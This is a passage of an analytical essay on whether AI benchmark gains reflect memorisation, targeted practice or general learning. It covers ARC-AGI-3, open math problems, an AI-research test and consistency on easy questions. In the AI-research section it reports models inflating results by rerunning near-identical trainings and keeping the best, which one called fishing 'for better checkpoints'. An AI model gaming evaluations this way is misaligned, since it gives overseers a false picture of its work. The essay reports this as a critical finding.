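But the adapter cannot produce such scores by itself. Sol had the same two kinds of memory feature and scored only 38.3%, even though it played the easier public games. Unlike the replay harness, the adapter holds no information about any game, so Astra could remember only what it had seen or worked out while playing. Human testers also remember their own thoughts between moves. A person limited to short notes would probably do worse, but that would not mean the person's intelligence came from memory.

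The standard score therefore measures learning together with the ability to write useful notes, a real skill that people who took the test did not need. The adapter score is closer to the conditions for people and to the way customers use the model. The standard harness keeps conditions the same for every developer, but it may not be equally fair to all of them, since some may have trained their models to work in a way similar to the harness. The choice of score matters for rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points on the standard harness, but the results with adapters do not include Claude Fable 5.2.

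Some harnesses give a model more than general memory but less than ready-made solutions. Frieder's system for the 2026 competition scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. Its model tests ideas about a game with short batches of moves, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. These methods are useful for investigating almost anything, but a person chose them with these games in mind. Some of the credit for the score therefore belongs to that person, and the foundation would not count such a system as unprepared.

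### Whether practice explains the rise

A hidden set prevents a model from memorising the games. The first two versions also had hidden sets, however, and the foundation thinks practice on generated puzzles still raised scores. Developers could generate many similar games once the public games and design rules were published. The foundation acknowledged this risk and promised to discount the resulting gains as far as possible. It can't inspect a developer's training data, though it can refuse a specially built harness.

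The rapid rise could mean that developers trained the models heavily on similar games, or that the models became much better at exploring and planning in general. As evidence from outside the benchmark, OpenAI reports that Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after Sol's training data ended. The challenge was randomised, so Sol could not have memorised the moves. However, the game is a sequel, and a model trained on a lot of text about the first game would already have much of the knowledge it needs.

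Practice on generated games might also teach a model habits that it could use in other unfamiliar situations, such as testing one idea at a time and writing down the rules it finds. To check this, an examiner would need a test that requires exploration but looks nothing like a game on a grid. If Astra's lead over older models were as large on that test, narrow practice would be a poor explanation for it.

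### The result by Chollet's definition

Chollet's formula counts both experience and starting knowledge. The action-efficiency score is a reasonable measure of experience, at least within the game, but it does not measure starting knowledge. The designers try to keep starting knowledge equal by using only basic ideas, as in the grid puzzles.

A player who has practised thousands of similar games can therefore get the same score as a beginner, although the experienced player would rate much lower under Chollet's formula. Astra and a member of the public do not start with similar knowledge, though many of the human testers had presumably played video games too.

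R&D World reports that in one run with the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves on average than the human baseline on the levels it completed. Astra may have learned the rules faster than people, guessed them more easily because of its training, or planned better once it knew them. The foundation has some of the data needed to separate these explanations. For each game, it estimates the fewest actions that a player who already understands the rules would need. The extra actions in a first attempt are roughly the ones used to learn the rules. If a model's first attempts came very close to the minimum on games with rules that nobody could see in advance, it would have done hardly any exploring, which would be a reason to suspect that it had practised on something similar.

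The score also ignores computation. Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, and the standard run cost about $475 per game. Human testers received about $20 per game even if they solved every one. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing power, so the expense does not count against Astra by his definition, but it matters to anyone paying for the learning. In the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum reasoning effort cost less ($26,098) than its run at medium effort ($48,090, with a score of 38.6%) because it needed far fewer moves.

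Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that a model can work out the rules of a game it has not seen in about as many moves as people need, or fewer, but they do not show that Astra makes better use of all its experience, including its training, than a person does. The foundation called the result a step change in capability but did not treat it as proof of human-level general intelligence, partly because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

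A few researchers have built systems with much less prior training, which makes this part of Chollet's definition easier to judge. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that starts with no training. It learns for an hour and a half on one graphics card from about a thousand puzzles, including the examples, but not the answers, in the test puzzles. It solves 44% of the public test puzzles in version 1 and 7% of those in version 2. In the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million parameters, also untrained at the start, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for version 2.

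A system that needs little training may still start with a lot of knowledge. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program without a neural network that solves 13.33% of the public test puzzles in version 2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time for each. It needs no practice puzzles, but its makers wrote basic ideas about objects and patterns into it by hand, and Chollet's formula would count those as prior knowledge. Vakde's network has far less built in. It scores 44%, much lower than large models. Vakde argues that the puzzles from 2019 are still a useful test of how much a system can learn from very little data.

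## AI performance on problems with no known answer and on open-ended work

A model that solves an open problem in mathematics can't have stored the solution, because nobody knew it. A private test puzzle may also be new to the model, but its designers know the answer, and a developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles for training. Evidence from open problems is recent. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but those problems had known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes.

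Some problems listed as open have already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site, but mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. A model's training data could have included one of these forgotten solutions. This is not a plausible explanation for a model's success on famous problems, because specialists would know if a proof existed.

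### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers.

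Proofs can't be guessed, so a success rate of about 9% isn't comparable to the same score on a multiple-choice exam, where it would be worse than guessing. One of the papers is 199 pages long and concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part runs from 0 to 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had managed to exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model proved that there are none with a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so there are none below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is now known to contain no zeros.

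The 9% is not very useful as a score, because it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues mention that the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), objects that OpenAI has not explained how it selected the problems.

People seem to have contributed little to most of the solutions. OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. But it published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained a useful hint. The zeta paper did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues think it took far more computing time than the three-hour average.

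Although the model could not have stored the solutions, it had certainly stored many of the techniques. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less related, and called both solutions "deeply creative". The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits all 372 solutions with "clever new ideas" (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). These descriptions are consistent, because noticing that an old technique will work on an unrelated problem is a new idea, and by Sauer's account mathematicians often work that way.

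### The Riemann hypothesis and Alpöge's part in the proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

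The Riemann hypothesis is much harder than most of the problems in OpenAI's results, but a person had a larger part in solving it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Choosing an approach is a large part of solving a hard problem. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

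When people and AI solve a problem together, dividing the credit may be impossible. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It refused to count one joint solution after an author said that sharply separating human from AI reasoning would be practically impossible. A second author said that the human collaborators had made some of the most important decisions.

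### Whether AI solves only the easy problems

In spring 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, said that AI had been good at working through a long list of obscure problems and "knocking off the easiest". That was a reasonable description at the time, when about fifty of the problems had been solved and some six hundred remained.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, either by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Mentions measure fame rather than difficulty, but many people have probably tried and failed to solve a problem that hundreds of papers discuss.

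Two counts also provide evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples. A fast computer can sometimes find these by trial and error, since a single number is enough to disprove a claim about all whole numbers. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues' count for the October release is almost the same (78 of 372, or 21%).

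### What mathematical training could explain

A model that solves a famous open problem cannot have memorized the answer, and the solved problems span too many fields for the skill to be as narrow as S.F.'s method for remembering digits. Training on a much larger scale could still explain the results, since mathematics is especially well suited to reinforcement learning. By Gignac and Szodorai's definition, an open problem would then be a new question of a very familiar type, and solving it would indicate expertise. By Chollet's definition, how much intelligence the result indicates depends on how much relevant mathematics the model had already absorbed, which is surely more than any mathematician has read.

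If this explanation is right, the skill seems less narrow than the word "trained" suggests. The training can't have included a worked solution to the problem, and the model had to choose among methods from different fields without knowing whether any of them would work. A model that can do this has learned something that applies across mathematics. The open problems don't show whether it would learn equally well outside mathematics.

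A developer could find out more by leaving one branch of mathematics, such as knot theory, out of a model's training. If the model then read a single textbook and began to solve open problems about knots, that would be strong evidence of an ability to learn. If it first needed many thousands of exercises, its success in other branches would look more like the result of practice. The experiment would be expensive, and removing every trace of the subject from the training data would be difficult.

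### A training method the models had not seen

AI research is a useful comparison with mathematics. Models know the subject well, but testing an idea requires training a model and waiting for the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around a recent human discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

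Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs of the same useless method will be about 1.5 points above its average. The models' notes show that they recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as a way "to fish for better checkpoints".

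Neither model had seen the paper, so neither could have recalled the answer from it. Some newer models had probably read it, but knowing the idea did not solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the supplied code for that name, so Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. It still did not match the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Part of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out the research.

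The test has one target and few models, and it compares the models with a human project that worked. Researchers rarely publish projects that fail. A competent team with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO might also have found nothing. Without such teams for comparison, it is hard to tell from the 15% figure how far the models are behind people. The test shows only that these models did not repeat in machine learning what OpenAI's later model did in mathematics.

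### Easy questions asked many times

Models that solve open problems still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or the layout of a picture. Typical tasks are counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them and naming the colours of letters in a neon sign.

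Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly on all four of four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The last column below shows what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
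|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Astra and Opus differ by less than 7 points on a single try, but by 29 points when every answer has to be right. The larger gap matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Still, the models are more consistent than they would be if their errors were random, because many of their failures are on questions they get wrong every time.

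Failing one question in a family hardly predicts failing the others. In most families where a leading model made mistakes, they were all on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. The model therefore usually has the skill, but some detail of the question keeps it from applying that skill. Different models also tend to fail on the same question, so some versions are probably harder than intended.

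Few of the errors came from stored answers. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent these mistakes. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Most of the errors are therefore weak evidence about reasoning or learning, although they show that skill in one kind of task does not guarantee skill in another.

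The selection of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of their trial models got it wrong and at least three out of four people got its original version right. Even so, people answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that in a single try on the full set. All four people were right on only 63% of the originals. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

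### Work without a checkable answer

OpenAI's model started from problems that people had already posed. Nicholas Williams, also quoted in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians first have to work out what the good conjectures are. A proof checker cannot assess whether a conjecture is good.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly criticizes tests of AI research because most cover narrow tasks with easily verified results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) instead gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

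Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. The best two models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job had failed at every task. A later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores, and none met the standard for employees.

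*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues are evidence that a gap exists. Trained skill would explain it well, since developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can mark. But open-ended work also tends to take longer and to depend on knowing how an organisation does things. Epoch AI's employees have had time to learn that, and a capable new recruit might not meet the standard on the first day either. A fairer test of learning would be to start a recruit and a model on the same job and compare them after a month.

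### Whether AI reasoning depends on domain knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation made a stronger claim in *ARC-AGI-3*, its paper on the games it released in March 2026. It argued that reasoning models can automate any field if the underlying model knows enough about the field and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. The foundation took this as a sign that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge, and added, "Human reasoning capability is not bound by domain knowledge."

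Success in mathematics fits the claim, because mathematics meets both conditions. The foundation predicted less accurately how far that success would go. It wrote that machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". Eight months after the games came out, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The foundation could reply that a person guided the work and that a proof, however important, need not change how mathematicians think.

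Evidence against the claim would have to come from a field where a model reasons well with little knowledge or without exact feedback. The foundation's own games are the best candidate, because they require no specialised knowledge and the latest models play them well. But the models could have gained the knowledge they needed by practising on similar games.

Both conditions seem to hold in Epoch AI's research test, since the models knew a great deal about machine learning and each experiment produced a number, yet the models failed. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that the feedback was not exact, because the scores varied by chance and the models exploited this. But the claim then needs a definition of "exact" that can be applied before seeing the results. Speed and cost probably matter too. A model can check thousands of small steps in a proof in the time one training run takes.

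### Uneven ability in people

People's abilities are also uneven, so the foundation's contrast between people and models is too simple. S.F.'s enormous memory for digits did not extend to letters. Mathematicians usually work in one or two fields, whereas OpenAI's model produced results in most fields. An exam made of tasks that suit models would make people look as erratic as *Humanity's First Exam* makes models look. Among the 315 questions that Kelly and colleagues first considered, people did worst on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%) and best on visual ones (84%), while models did best on the mathematical and symbolic ones and worst on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always get right.

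Uneven performance is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks general learning ability, since people have that ability and are also uneven. But the foundation could restate its point in terms of learning. A chess player who knows no law can study and become a competent lawyer without anyone redesigning the player's brain. When a model is weak at something, its successor is often much better, but usually because the developer trained it differently. In that case the developer found and closed the gap, and the improvement does not show that either model could have closed it alone.
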